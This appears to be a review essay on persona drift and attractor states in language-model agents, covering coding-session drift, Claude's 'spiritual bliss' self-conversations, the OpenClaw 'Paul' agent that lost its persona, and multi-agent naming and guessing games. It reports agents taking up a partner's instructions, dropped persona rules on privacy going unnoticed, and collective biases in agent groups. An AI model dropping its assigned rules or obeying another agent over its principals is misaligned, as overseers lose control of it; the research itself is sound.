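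Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 points. The largest gap measured at all twelve points was 0.83, for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1 stayed close to zero. Neither the model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so newer models do not all stay in character better.

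The filler control is evidence against the simplest version of the attention account, in which the conversation dilutes the prompt merely by being long. Shuffled pieces of a real session, or a session about something else, shifted the answers about as much as the original did, so the cause is real agentic work in general. The shift was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly instead of building up over thousands of steps.

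This result does not necessarily conflict with the Assistant Axis study, in which coding hardly moved the models, because the two teams measured different things. Lu and colleagues tracked activations while the models answered coding questions. Ding and colleagues asked about preferences after the coding had stopped, and report that steering activations along one axis they tested did not reproduce their behavioural scores. On questions about identity, the models scored near the maximum with or without the real session. They still identified themselves as AI systems but talked more freely about their tastes.

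Coding tools "compact" a session that is outgrowing the context, replacing older conversation with a summary. Compaction did not reliably reduce the drift. Across 169 compactions, with Claude Sonnet 5 reading the sessions, the gap fell by an average of 0.03 points, which Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to count as no meaningful change. However, the average gap in these sessions was only 0.165, so the drop was nearly a fifth of it. In the main session, the first five compactions increased the drift of four Anthropic models about as often as they reduced it. This would make sense if any real coding material can shift the answers, since a summary of coding work is still coding material.

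Restating the persona worked much better. The team inserted one short exchange, about 78 tokens long, that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to answer with a bare command. Scores rose to near the maximum on almost every model. But telling a model that it has no aesthetic preferences nearly gives it the answer to a question about its favourite language. Models that had hardly drifted also rose to the maximum. On some other formatting tasks, a control exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona helped just as much. Ding and colleagues call the exchange a generic amplifier of compliance.

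The headline figures from the 23-model comparison are limited because every model read a transcript that Claude had helped to write, with the assistant's turns presented as the model's own. GPT or Gemini may therefore have been continuing in Claude's manner instead of losing its own character. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested every model on its own sessions. The source of the transcript does affect drift, since Codex sessions produced about half as much as Claude Code sessions in the same model.

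The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When five judges scored the larger set of sessions, they disagreed about whether the average gap was positive or negative, and the gap in the combined scores from Claude Sonnet and GPT was indistinguishable from zero. The judges did agree on which models drifted more. In the main session, an effect also appeared on a measure that needed no judge. When asked for one command and nothing else, the four Anthropic models often broke the format after reading the real transcript, and several other models wrote far longer answers than they did after filler. The ranking of the models and the change in their manner are therefore safer conclusions than any specific estimate of the gap in points.

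### Two copies of Claude

A programmer keeps bringing new errors and files into a conversation with a model, while in a conversation between two models, all new material comes from the models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published alongside the model in May 2025, describes 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each between two instances of the model. In 90 to 100% of them, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They moved on to effusive gratitude, then to spiritual or poetic language. By the end, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, emoji or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

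Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. When an automated auditor gave the model specific tasks, including harmful ones, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. One of them began with hidden network nodes and cryptocurrency laundering and ended in Buddhist verse.

When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. The later stages therefore seem to occur only when the conversation continues after both sides have finished.

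In *Claude Finds God*, a magazine interview, Bowman and Fish, two of the Anthropic researchers involved, say that the behaviour took little prompting. Fish had tried to lead the models as little as possible. Bowman had tried instead to provoke the apocalyptic prophecies he had seen in transcripts online, and got almost none. According to Bowman, a prompt can steer a conversation elsewhere, but models left to discuss a topic will reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion and continue from there.

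### How to detect an attractor

The word "attractor" comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time, where it means a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from many different starting points. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x with 0.8x + 2 moves it towards 10, whatever the starting value. Starting from 0, the values are 2, 3.6, 4.88 and so on. Starting from 20, they are 18, 16.4, 15.12 and so on. Showing that conversations behave this way requires starting them from different places and finding that they end up close together.

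Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tried this with debates on 20 controversial topics. Their main comparison covers seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. Each debate began with a neutral statement and ran for 20 turns. The system prompts assigned one agent to support a proposition and the other to oppose it, and included reasons for each side. The two agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play.

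The researchers converted every response into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so that debates about different policies would not look different merely because of their vocabulary. They then compared the final responses. In self-play, the models' responses began in a shared region of the embedding space and moved over the turns toward a separate region for each model.

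Their numerical test of this separation is weaker than it looks. For each model, it divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models in their table pass, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But the score cannot fall below 1. An average squared distance between two sets always contains the spread of both sets, which gives

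score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread

Four of the eight models score below 2, which is what two identical sets of endpoints would score. These models' regions may still be distinct, but this score cannot show it.

Stronger evidence is that the models again moved into separate regions when they were given neutral "discussant" roles instead of supporter and opposer. Three repetitions of selected debates also ended in similar places. A judge model found recognisable habits in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku scored 0.331 for commenting on the conversation itself, while the next highest, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.116. Grok disagreed most, and Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, was forceful but agreed with nearly everything.

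In mixed play, which pairs different models, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means reaching the partner's endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku only 0.266. Haiku's partners also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. The distance between the two models' endpoints shrank by 23.6% on average, but the change ranged from a 68% reduction for the two small GPT models to a slight increase for Grok and Gemini Flash. The models also moved a good deal in directions that led to neither endpoint, so a mixed debate is not simply a blend of the two models' habits.

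The opinions of Gemini, GPT and Qwen debaters tended to drift towards neutrality, whether they started as supporters or opposers, though some GPT opposers became supporters. Grok debaters kept to a strong position throughout.

### Character, agreement or repetition

It is still unclear why conversations settle where they do. One possible explanation is the character a model acquires in training. This fits the debates well, since changing the roles left each model's region roughly where it was, while changing the model moved it. It also fits Claude's tendency to reach the same spiritual themes from very different beginnings. However, this explanation does not identify which part of training is responsible. Bowman and Fish point out that successive Claude models differ in pre-training data and in several parts of fine-tuning, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment.

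Another possible explanation is mutual agreement. Suppose a model leans slightly towards warmth, and each reply is 10% warmer than the message it answers. After 30 replies, warmth has grown about 17-fold. Bowman credits this account to the blogger Scott Alexander and thinks it is about right. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that such a loop should make the conversation more and more manic, whereas the real ones eventually wind down into near silence. Fish added that they pass through distinct phases and do not simply go deeper into philosophy. In the debates, the models did not talk each other into ever more extreme opinions either, and Grok settled into a region of its own despite agreeing the least. Agreement may well lead two copies of Claude into bliss, but a conversation can settle without much agreement.

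The third possible explanation is repetition in the context. A phrase that has appeared many times becomes a likely continuation, and each repetition makes it more likely. The thousands of spiral emoji look like a result of this process. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment in which a model with no partner to agree with kept paraphrasing its own output and ended up alternating between two versions.

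The way the harness labels messages can also affect drift. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) studied "echoing", in which one agent takes over its partner's role, so that a client seeking advice might start to talk like the adviser. With an ordinary transcript, human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82% of conversations, depending on which two models were talking. When Luo and Laban instead labelled each earlier message "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the agent about to speak, without changing its wording, the annotators found no echoing. Drift in the client's concerns and emotions also declined, but much less. Some apparent contagion between agents may therefore come from a transcript that leaves it unclear who said what. This might explain why the chatbot in Li and colleagues' experiments took up its partner's instructions.

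The model's trained character is the best-supported explanation of where a conversation ends up, because different models end up in different places. Agreement and repetition better explain how it gets there, but they are hard to separate, since agreeing with someone usually involves repeating part of what they said. One could test them separately by deleting the older turns as two copies of Claude talk. If the conversation still became steadily more blissful, the accumulated repetition would matter less than the exchange of compliments.

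### When and how to remind a model

If recent text can pull a model away from its persona, putting the persona back into the recent text should help. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) compared several ways of doing this. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. There were 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, with symptoms of moderate or high intensity. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54.

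The reminders varied in content and timing. One was a fixed two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt, and another repeated the whole persona. For a third, a monitoring model read the last four messages and a table of symptoms that the student was showing too much or too little, then wrote two to four sentences of specific advice. Some reminders came at three fixed times, and others came whenever the total had moved more than about four points from its first value. The model playing the student saw each reminder for only one reply.

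| Reminder | Timing | First score | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific advice | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

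The last column compares rates of decline from the second rating onwards, since no reminder could take effect before then. Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Sending reminders only after drift appeared gave no overall advantage, perhaps because such reminders always come late. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since drift usually triggered four or five fixed-content reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

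The effect also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the score stayed roughly level between two ratings if a reminder came between them, and otherwise fell by about five points. This difference is partly due to timing, because the intervals without a reminder include the steep decline at the start. Even so, it suggests that a reminder works mainly while it is recent, as both the attention account and the Assistant Axis results would predict.

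Specific advice did far better than the rest, but the test favoured it. The monitoring model worked from a list of the symptoms the judges would later count, and its targets were the judges' own ratings. Telling a model to lose its train of thought will raise its score for that symptom, whether or not it makes the student more convincing as a person. Leins and colleagues treat the result as exploratory and call for separate tests of its components.

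It is also unclear how much of the decline was a loss of persona. A real student might describe a difficult lesson, move on to other things and show fewer symptoms later in the conversation. The judges saw only the latest few messages and had no human conversations to compare them with. Still, a fall from 27.5 to 7.6 is too large to dismiss. The assigned character became more like an ordinary, attentive speaker, possibly because the model's default assistant character was coming through. In the therapy conversations of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, models moved away from the default character.

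The original persona stayed in the system prompt throughout these conversations, so even the two-sentence reminder could refer to it. The harness running Fraile Navarro's assistant Paul stopped sending the persona after the first request, so an instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt would not have helped.

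## An agent that stopped being Paul: persona, history and an automatic message

Paul was a personal assistant that ran around the clock on a customised version of OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and talked with its user through the chat service Discord. It used Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent's reply referred to Paul as someone else and said it could not message the user on Discord, even though the greeting had just come from there. The user contradicted it ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate"), and on the next turn the agent was chatting as Paul again.

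The agent then commented on its own memory and experience. Fraile Navarro prints these comments but does not use them as evidence. That seems wise, because a model can produce a fluent account of a lapse without access to its cause. He worked from a backup of the machine, which held the conversation, the persona files, the heartbeat instructions and the harness's source code from the time. He used the same version of the model in every experiment so that a model update could not explain the results.

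### The heartbeat as a suspect

A heartbeat reaches the model as if the user had typed it. According to Clawdbot's *Heartbeat (Gateway)*, documentation for OpenClaw under its earlier name, the default message arrives every 30 minutes. It tells the agent to read a file of standing instructions, consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check in on the user during the day. If nothing needs attention, the agent answers HEARTBEAT_OK, which the harness removes before anyone sees it. A section of the system prompt explains how heartbeats work. After a quiet eight-hour night, the last sixteen exchanges in the conversation would all be heartbeats and acknowledgements.

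Fraile Navarro first suspected that these exchanges had gradually displaced the Paul persona. He rebuilt the incident by calling the model directly with the original heartbeat message, the tool outputs and the labels that mark a message as coming from Discord, and let the model write its own replies to the heartbeats. He also replayed the recovered conversation word for word. In 46 trials, the agent never treated Paul as somebody else or showed any of the other signs of failure. A failure rate of a few per cent could still produce 46 clean trials, but repetition was clearly not enough to cause the problem reliably.

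All 46 trials had one thing in common that the real conversation lacked. The rebuilt version included the persona in every request.

### Seventeen thousand missing characters

OpenClaw can run a model through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the two programs then form the harness together. One command starts a session and another resumes it. In Paul's harness, the starting command included an extra block of system prompt with the persona, the heartbeat instructions and details of the chat channel. The resuming command left this block out, and Claude Code did not keep it between calls. OpenClaw's *CLI Backends*, documentation from the month of the incident, lists the same default, with the setting for when to send the system prompt set to "first". According to the documentation, follow-up turns will stay coherent, and the conversation itself did.

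The missing block was about 17,000 characters long and made up 38% of the system prompt in the session that Fraile Navarro logged. The rest was Claude Code's own prompt. From the second turn onwards, the model therefore received a coding tool's instructions followed by a conversation involving someone called Paul. Only the conversation indicated that the model was Paul, so a message addressed to Paul could easily look like part of somebody else's chat.

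The fault was also useful. It removed the persona and left the conversation intact, which is hard to arrange in a system like Smallville.

### Sixty sessions

The main experiment varied how often the harness sent the persona (on every turn or only on the first) and how many heartbeats came before the user's original greeting (1, 3, 7 or 15). For each number of heartbeats, Fraile Navarro ran ten sessions with the persona sent only on the first turn and five with it sent on every turn.

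He looked for three failures in the reply: sending a heartbeat acknowledgement to a person, failing to recognise the Discord channel, and "identity dissociation", which means treating Paul as someone else. A language model from a different family judged the last two without knowing which condition a reply came from. A human coder, also blind to the condition, agreed closely with the model (kappa was 0.93 for the channel and 0.80 for identity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

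| Persona | Heartbeats | Acknowledgement sent to a person | Channel not recognised | Paul treated as someone else | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 1 to 15 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| First turn only | 1 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 4/10 | 7/10 | 6/10 | 7/10 |
| First turn only | 15 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

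Without the persona, 37 of 40 sessions failed in some way, compared with none of the 20 sessions with it. More heartbeats did not lead to more failures, although the last column could hardly have shown an increase because every session already failed with one heartbeat. The identity column could have risen a little more, but it shows no steady trend either. These results don't support a gradual build-up, though the experiment could not have detected a small one.

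The number of heartbeats did change how the agents failed. After one heartbeat, five of the ten replies to the greeting contained only the acknowledgement. That number fell to three, then one, then zero as the heartbeats increased, and more of the agents explained in full sentences that the message was meant for Paul.

This matters to the person waiting for an answer because, according to Clawdbot's documentation, the harness strips the acknowledgement from the start or end of ordinary replies too, and drops any reply that contains nothing else. By Fraile Navarro's count, 9 of the 37 failed replies would never have reached the user. Another 19 would have arrived without the acknowledgement, the best clue to what had gone wrong, leaving the user with a puzzling remark about Paul. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a harness that handles this better. If an agent answers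 a heartbeat with only a silence marker, the harness sends nothing, but if it answers a person that way, the person gets a notice to try again.

Some of these failures may have had little to do with identity. The missing block contained the heartbeat instructions as well as the persona, and an agent that hasn't been told what HEARTBEAT_OK means might well use it in the wrong place. The missing channel details could also explain why the agent did not recognise Discord. Fraile Navarro tested the Discord explanation by restoring the persona for the user's greeting but leaving out the line that named Discord as the channel. All ten sessions went well, as did ten more in which he restored that line too. None of his follow-ups restored the persona without the heartbeat instructions.

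Restoring the persona block also worked in the middle of a conversation. In five sessions, the persona was present on the first turn, missing on the second and restored on the third. In all five, the agent spoke of Paul in the third person while the persona was missing and in the first person once it was back.

### A human exchange in place of a heartbeat

A further test showed that the missing persona could not explain everything. Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a conversation in which a person and the agent exchanged many details about Paul. He then resumed the session without the persona and sent the greeting. None of the 20 agents treated Paul as someone else, whether or not the greeting carried its Discord labels.

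| Persona when the greeting arrived | Preceding history | Paul treated as someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0/20 |
| Present | Exchange with a person | Not reported separately |
| Absent | One heartbeat | 8/10 |
| Absent | Exchange with a person | 0/20 |

One of the four conditions is missing, but its absence does not prevent the calculation. Call the unreported rate x. Removing the persona after a human exchange gave 0%, having only heartbeats with the persona in place gave 0%, and the two changes together gave 80%. The interaction effect is therefore

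80 − 0 − 0 + x = 80 + x

Since x cannot be negative, the interaction is at least 80 percentage points on these figures. The samples are small, so the true rates could be rather different. But the least favourable ends of the 95% intervals for the three known rates still give an interaction of at least 49 − 16 − 16, or 17 points, so the failure needed both changes.

That makes it an interaction in the strict sense, though a less exotic one than "emergent" might suggest. The persona alone kept the agent speaking as Paul, and so did a good conversation alone, so persona and history were substitutes for each other. If we count the sessions that went well, and assume that all would go well with both in place, the interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 + 20 = −80, where the terms stand for both, persona only, good conversation only, and neither.

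It is less clear which feature of the heartbeat made the difference. A heartbeat is automatic, but it is also short and has almost nothing to do with Paul, whereas the human exchange contained a lot about him. Fraile Navarro acknowledges that he cannot separate the effects of these differences. It would help to test an automatic message that addressed Paul by name and asked about his week, and a human exchange about something impersonal. If the impersonal human exchange also led to failures, the automation would matter less than the lack of cues about the persona.

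The test also covered only the next turn, so it does not show how long a conversation can substitute for a persona that the harness no longer sends.

### Represented and enacted identity

In February, a single contradiction from the user had seemed to fix the problem. When Fraile Navarro sent the same contradiction to the 37 failed sessions, ordinary conversation returned in only 13. The most common response was to treat the correction as also meant for someone else. One agent replied, "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me."

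Most of the agents that recovered no longer spoke as Paul. He asked agents that were chatting normally again, "who am I talking to right now?", and put the same question to agents that had kept their persona throughout. Of 18 recovered agents, 13 said they were Claude and did not accept Paul as themselves, four said they were Claude and described Paul as a name or role ("Claude 'Paul' is the bot name"), and one spoke as Paul. All 17 agents that had kept their persona spoke as Paul, usually mentioning the underlying model ("Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood").

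Fraile Navarro describes this as a difference between represented and enacted identity. An identity is represented when the context contains information about it, and enacted when the model uses "I" to refer to it. The four agents that called Paul a label are the clearest example. They had the name and connected it with the bot, but spoke as Claude.

A second test shows how easily a user could miss this. In ten sessions without the persona, he removed the name "Paul" from the greeting. None of the agents treated Paul as someone else, and all appeared to work normally. But when asked directly, all ten identified themselves as Claude, so the name in the original greeting had only revealed the change.

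This complicates the result from the human exchange. Those 20 agents did not visibly disown Paul, but neither did the ten that turned out to be speaking as Claude. The greeting after the human exchange presumably still contained Paul's name, which exposed the change in most of the heartbeat sessions, so the lack of visible dissociation is some evidence that these agents were still speaking as Paul. But Fraile Navarro does not report asking them who they were. If they too had answered "Claude", then a missing persona would be enough to change who the agent means by "I", and the conversation would affect only whether anybody noticed. The 80-point interaction would still hold for visible dissociation but might disappear for answers to the direct question. Fraile Navarro's own conclusions seem to conflict, since he concludes from this test that conversation can carry the persona forward but later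 writes that conversational evidence alone could not sustain it.

"I'm Claude" may not be a mistake. The model was Claude, and the agents that spoke as Paul usually said so too. Fraile Navarro does not take the answers as evidence of consciousness, and he proposes studying the model's internal activations to find out what changes when it stops speaking as Paul. Until someone does, "enacted" mainly describes how the model answers a question about itself. Losing the persona file is a practical concern either way, because the file may also contain rules, such as what to keep private. A harness that drops the file also drops those rules, while the chat continues to look normal.

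### How secure the findings are

The scheme for coding the identity answers was revised twice after the coders disagreed. The original scheme had separate categories for agents that identified as Paul and agents that claimed both identities. Nearly every agent that spoke as Paul also mentioned the model, so the three language models acting as coders put between 6 and 17 of the 17 comparison agents in the Paul category. The second scheme counted only answers that claimed to be Paul without mentioning the model, and no agent in either group met that definition. The third scheme classified answers by which identity spoke in the first person. All three coders agreed on every answer under this scheme, which produced the figures of 1 in 18 and 17 in 17.

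A scheme that someone designs after seeing the answers deserves some suspicion, and Fraile Navarro reports this one as a secondary analysis. But the two groups also differed under the original scheme, whichever coder did the counting. The judge he had chosen in advance found that none of the 18 recovered agents identified as Paul, compared with 15 of the 17 others. The comparison group's score is perfect only under the revised scheme, but the difference between the groups is large under both.

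A bigger limitation is that the experiments cover only one model, one persona and one harness, with five or ten sessions in most cells. The heartbeats also came in quick succession, whereas fifteen of them would take seven and a half hours at the default interval. A different model might keep the persona longer, or lose it without any heartbeat.

The experiments also don't show where the name "Claude" came from. Fraile Navarro plausibly suggests that the agents fell back on the default assistant character they had from training. But the name could also have come from Claude Code's own prompt, which remained in the context and presumably identified the model as Claude. Running the same test on a harness whose prompt doesn't name the model would distinguish between these explanations.

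### The repair

About three months after the incident, someone else reported the same fault to OpenClaw's developers after noticing that resumed sessions behaved like generic Claude. Users of two other agent programs, including Claude Code itself, have reported similar losses. OpenClaw now sends the persona on every turn by default but keeps the old behaviour as a legacy mode, so anyone using that mode or an older version can still lose a persona this way.

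According to the latest edition of OpenClaw's *CLI backends*, OpenClaw's system prompt now replaces Claude Code's default prompt on agent turns instead of following it, though Claude Code still adds a short identity line. This removes most of the competing text, although in the experiments the persona had prevented every failure even when Claude Code's full prompt came before it.

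## Groups given one shared task: a naming game and a guessing game

Paul's failures involved a single agent. In a group, what one agent does also changes what other agents read, so an accident in one exchange can affect agents that took no part in it. Researchers studied this in two experiments, under much simpler conditions than those of a simulated town. All the agents in a group had the same task and ran on the same model, agents had personas only if the researchers added them, and each game was repeated dozens or hundreds of times.

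### Twenty-four agents choose a name

In a naming game, players must agree on a name for something without a leader or a vote. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, later published in *Science Advances*) ran the game with groups of 24 LLM agents. At each step, the program paired two agents at random. Each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50.

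The agents had no personas. The prompt contained a description of a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and the question of which letter Player 1 should pick to maximise its own points. It didn't mention a group or a change of partner. Each agent's memory was a list of its last five rounds, with both players' choices, the payoffs and the running score. The program shuffled the order of the letters every time, so the only lasting difference between two agents was the rounds they had played.

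Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents agreed on one letter by the 15th population round, a unit of time that scales with group size. Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 and groups that chose from all 26 letters also converged. Nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement across the whole group, but the convergence is not very surprising, since much simpler programs also converge in naming games.

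### A favourite that no agent starts with

When groups of Llama 3 agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they settled on A. The agents overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn, so the group's choice reflected a preference its members already had. To look for a group preference that individual agents lacked, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M and sampled thousands of first choices from agents with empty memories.

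| Model | First choices of M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. If anything, Llama 3 agents' first choices leaned towards Q, yet all their groups settled on M. The Claude result is much weaker, because 40 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The choice of letters also matters, since 24 of 40 Llama 3 groups chose F when the options were F and J, which is well within chance.

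To find out where the preference for M comes from, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured what a Llama 3.1 agent chooses after each possible history. After one round, the agent repeats its choice 99.4% of the time if the names matched and switches 97.3% of the time if they didn't. Averaged over the four possible histories, the chance of M is 48.7%, still not significantly different from 50%.

If agents always followed this rule, neither letter could become more common. When an agent about to say M meets one about to say Q, they fail to match and both switch, so the number of agents about to say M stays the same. A match also leaves that number unchanged. The group can reach agreement only if agents sometimes depart from the rule, and a longer memory gives them reasons to do so.

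Memory can amplify chance without favouring either letter, as an invented example shows. After a mismatch, an agent that remembers an earlier match keeps its letter, and any other agent switches. In the first round, A and B happen to match on M. C says M and D says Q, so both switch, and next time C will say Q and D will say M. In the second round, A meets C and B meets D. A says M and C says Q, so C switches to M, but A remembers its match and keeps M. B and D match on M. All four agents will now say M next, because of one lucky match in the first round. If every first choice had been the other letter, all four would now be about to say Q.

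Real agents kept to an earlier match much less often than this, and they didn't treat the two letters alike. After two rounds there are eight likely histories. Four of them end in a match, and the agent then repeats the matched letter at least 98.9% of the time. The other four end in a mismatch:

| First round (own choice, partner's choice) | Second round | The rule predicts | Actual chance of M |
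|---|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | Q | 54.9% |
| M, Q | Q, M | M | 84.8% |
| M, M | M, Q | Q | 15.9% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | M | 93.6% |

The agents in the top two rows have failed once with each letter. Those that should switch back to Q choose M 54.9% of the time, whereas those that should switch back to M choose Q only 15.2% of the time. The chance of choosing M averages 56.3% across all eight histories, and nearly four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the agents that failed with both letters. Once M is slightly more common, agents match on it more often, and a match makes them repeat it.

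"No individual bias" therefore means no bias with an empty memory. A single Llama 3.1 agent with two rounds in its memory is already biased, and this can be checked without running a group. But the group determines which memories occur and how often. Q is slightly ahead after one round, so a prediction based only on those figures would have picked the wrong winner. This is weak emergence in Bedau's sense, because the result follows from the agents' responses but can only be derived by working through the steps.

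A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning showed a similar effect. When the names were two random strings, its chance of choosing the favoured one rose from 50.6% on the first choice to 63.0% after one round. Instruction tuning therefore cannot be the only cause.

### What changes with the size of the group

The same research group later did this analysis on a large scale. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible content of its memory. They then simulated groups by drawing from these probabilities, which gave results close to those from calling the model each time and made it practical to simulate much larger groups.

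They tested eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, on four models. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had none. Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their first choice, but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

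Larger groups were more predictable. Choosing between "White" and "African", GPT-4o groups of four increasing sizes settled on "African" in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and finally 100% of runs. In a small group, a lucky run of matches can fill most agents' memories before a slight bias has time to matter. In a large one, such accidents mostly cancel out, and the bias decides the winner. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with an equation:

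dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k as they play another round, and the sum represents agents entering it. The equation has no random term, so the same starting shares always lead to the same outcome.

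The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Very large Llama groups reached no agreement on two of the pairs. So even a thousand runs with 24 agents may give the wrong forecast for a deployment of a different size.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents, which always chose the other letter. A committed agent's memory in effect no longer affects its choices.

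| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The group stayed in a mixed state if it had too few committed agents, and everyone switched if it had enough. The threshold of zero for Llama 3.1 is correct, since groups in which every agent began with Q moved to M without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people put the threshold at about 25%, while the thresholds here go up to 67%, which is a majority of the group. Especially for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the threshold depended on which letter the group already used, so the hidden preference that decided the original convention also made it harder to replace.

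The numbers are approximate. For three of the models, the committed agents had 30 population rounds to succeed, so a slower takeover would count as a failure. The Llama 3 figures come from three runs in which agents remembered three rounds instead of five.

### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game has a large scientific literature, and language models were presumably trained on much of it. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the whole game would turn out. The groups might therefore be reproducing published results instead of forming conventions spontaneously. Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a success,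 the code limits an agent's options to the matched name, which makes repeating it trivial.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked several models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population. The models always answered one player. An agent that knew only how to play with a single partner would stick to its first successful name, so different pairs in a group would settle on different names and prevent general agreement. The three researchers also defended the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game that treats all names alike.

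The critics have a point about the convergence. A model that has learned to repeat a successful choice has learned part of the answer, and the experiment cannot show how much that contributed. But the published literature on naming games does not report that M beats Q, and nothing in a learned script for reaching agreement would make a model abandon an established letter for one used by a committed minority. The preference for M must still come from training, because nothing in the experiment distinguishes the letters, but it doesn't seem to come from text about the experiment.

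### A guessing game that punishes agreement

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a guessing game in which agents usually fail if they all do the same thing, whereas the aim of the naming game is to agree. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They see their own earlier guesses but not anyone else's, and they don't know how many agents there are.

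Suppose the target is 183. If every agent repeatedly halves the remaining range, all ten guess 25, then 12, 18, 21 and 19, giving totals of 250, 120, 180, 210 and 190. They now know that 18 is too low and 19 is too high, but there is no whole number between them. The group could succeed if seven agents guessed 18 and three guessed 19, but no agent can know which number it should guess. Groups of simple programs that only halve the range solve the game when the target is divisible by ten, and otherwise alternate between guessing too low and too high.

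Riedl compared three prompts:

- The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range.
- The persona prompt added a paragraph of character description, drawn from a set of 20. One agent might be Andrej, a quantum computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what others might do.

He ran 200 groups with each prompt on GPT-4.1, 600 in all, and 100 groups with each prompt on four other models.

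The summary of the third prompt omits an important instruction, which tells agents to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to adapt their own guesses "to complement the group". If the agents then complement each other, they are following the prompt, although it doesn't specify which agents should guess high and which low. The experiment also can't measure an interaction effect between this instruction and personas, because it lacks one of the four necessary conditions, a group with the instruction but without personas.

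### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

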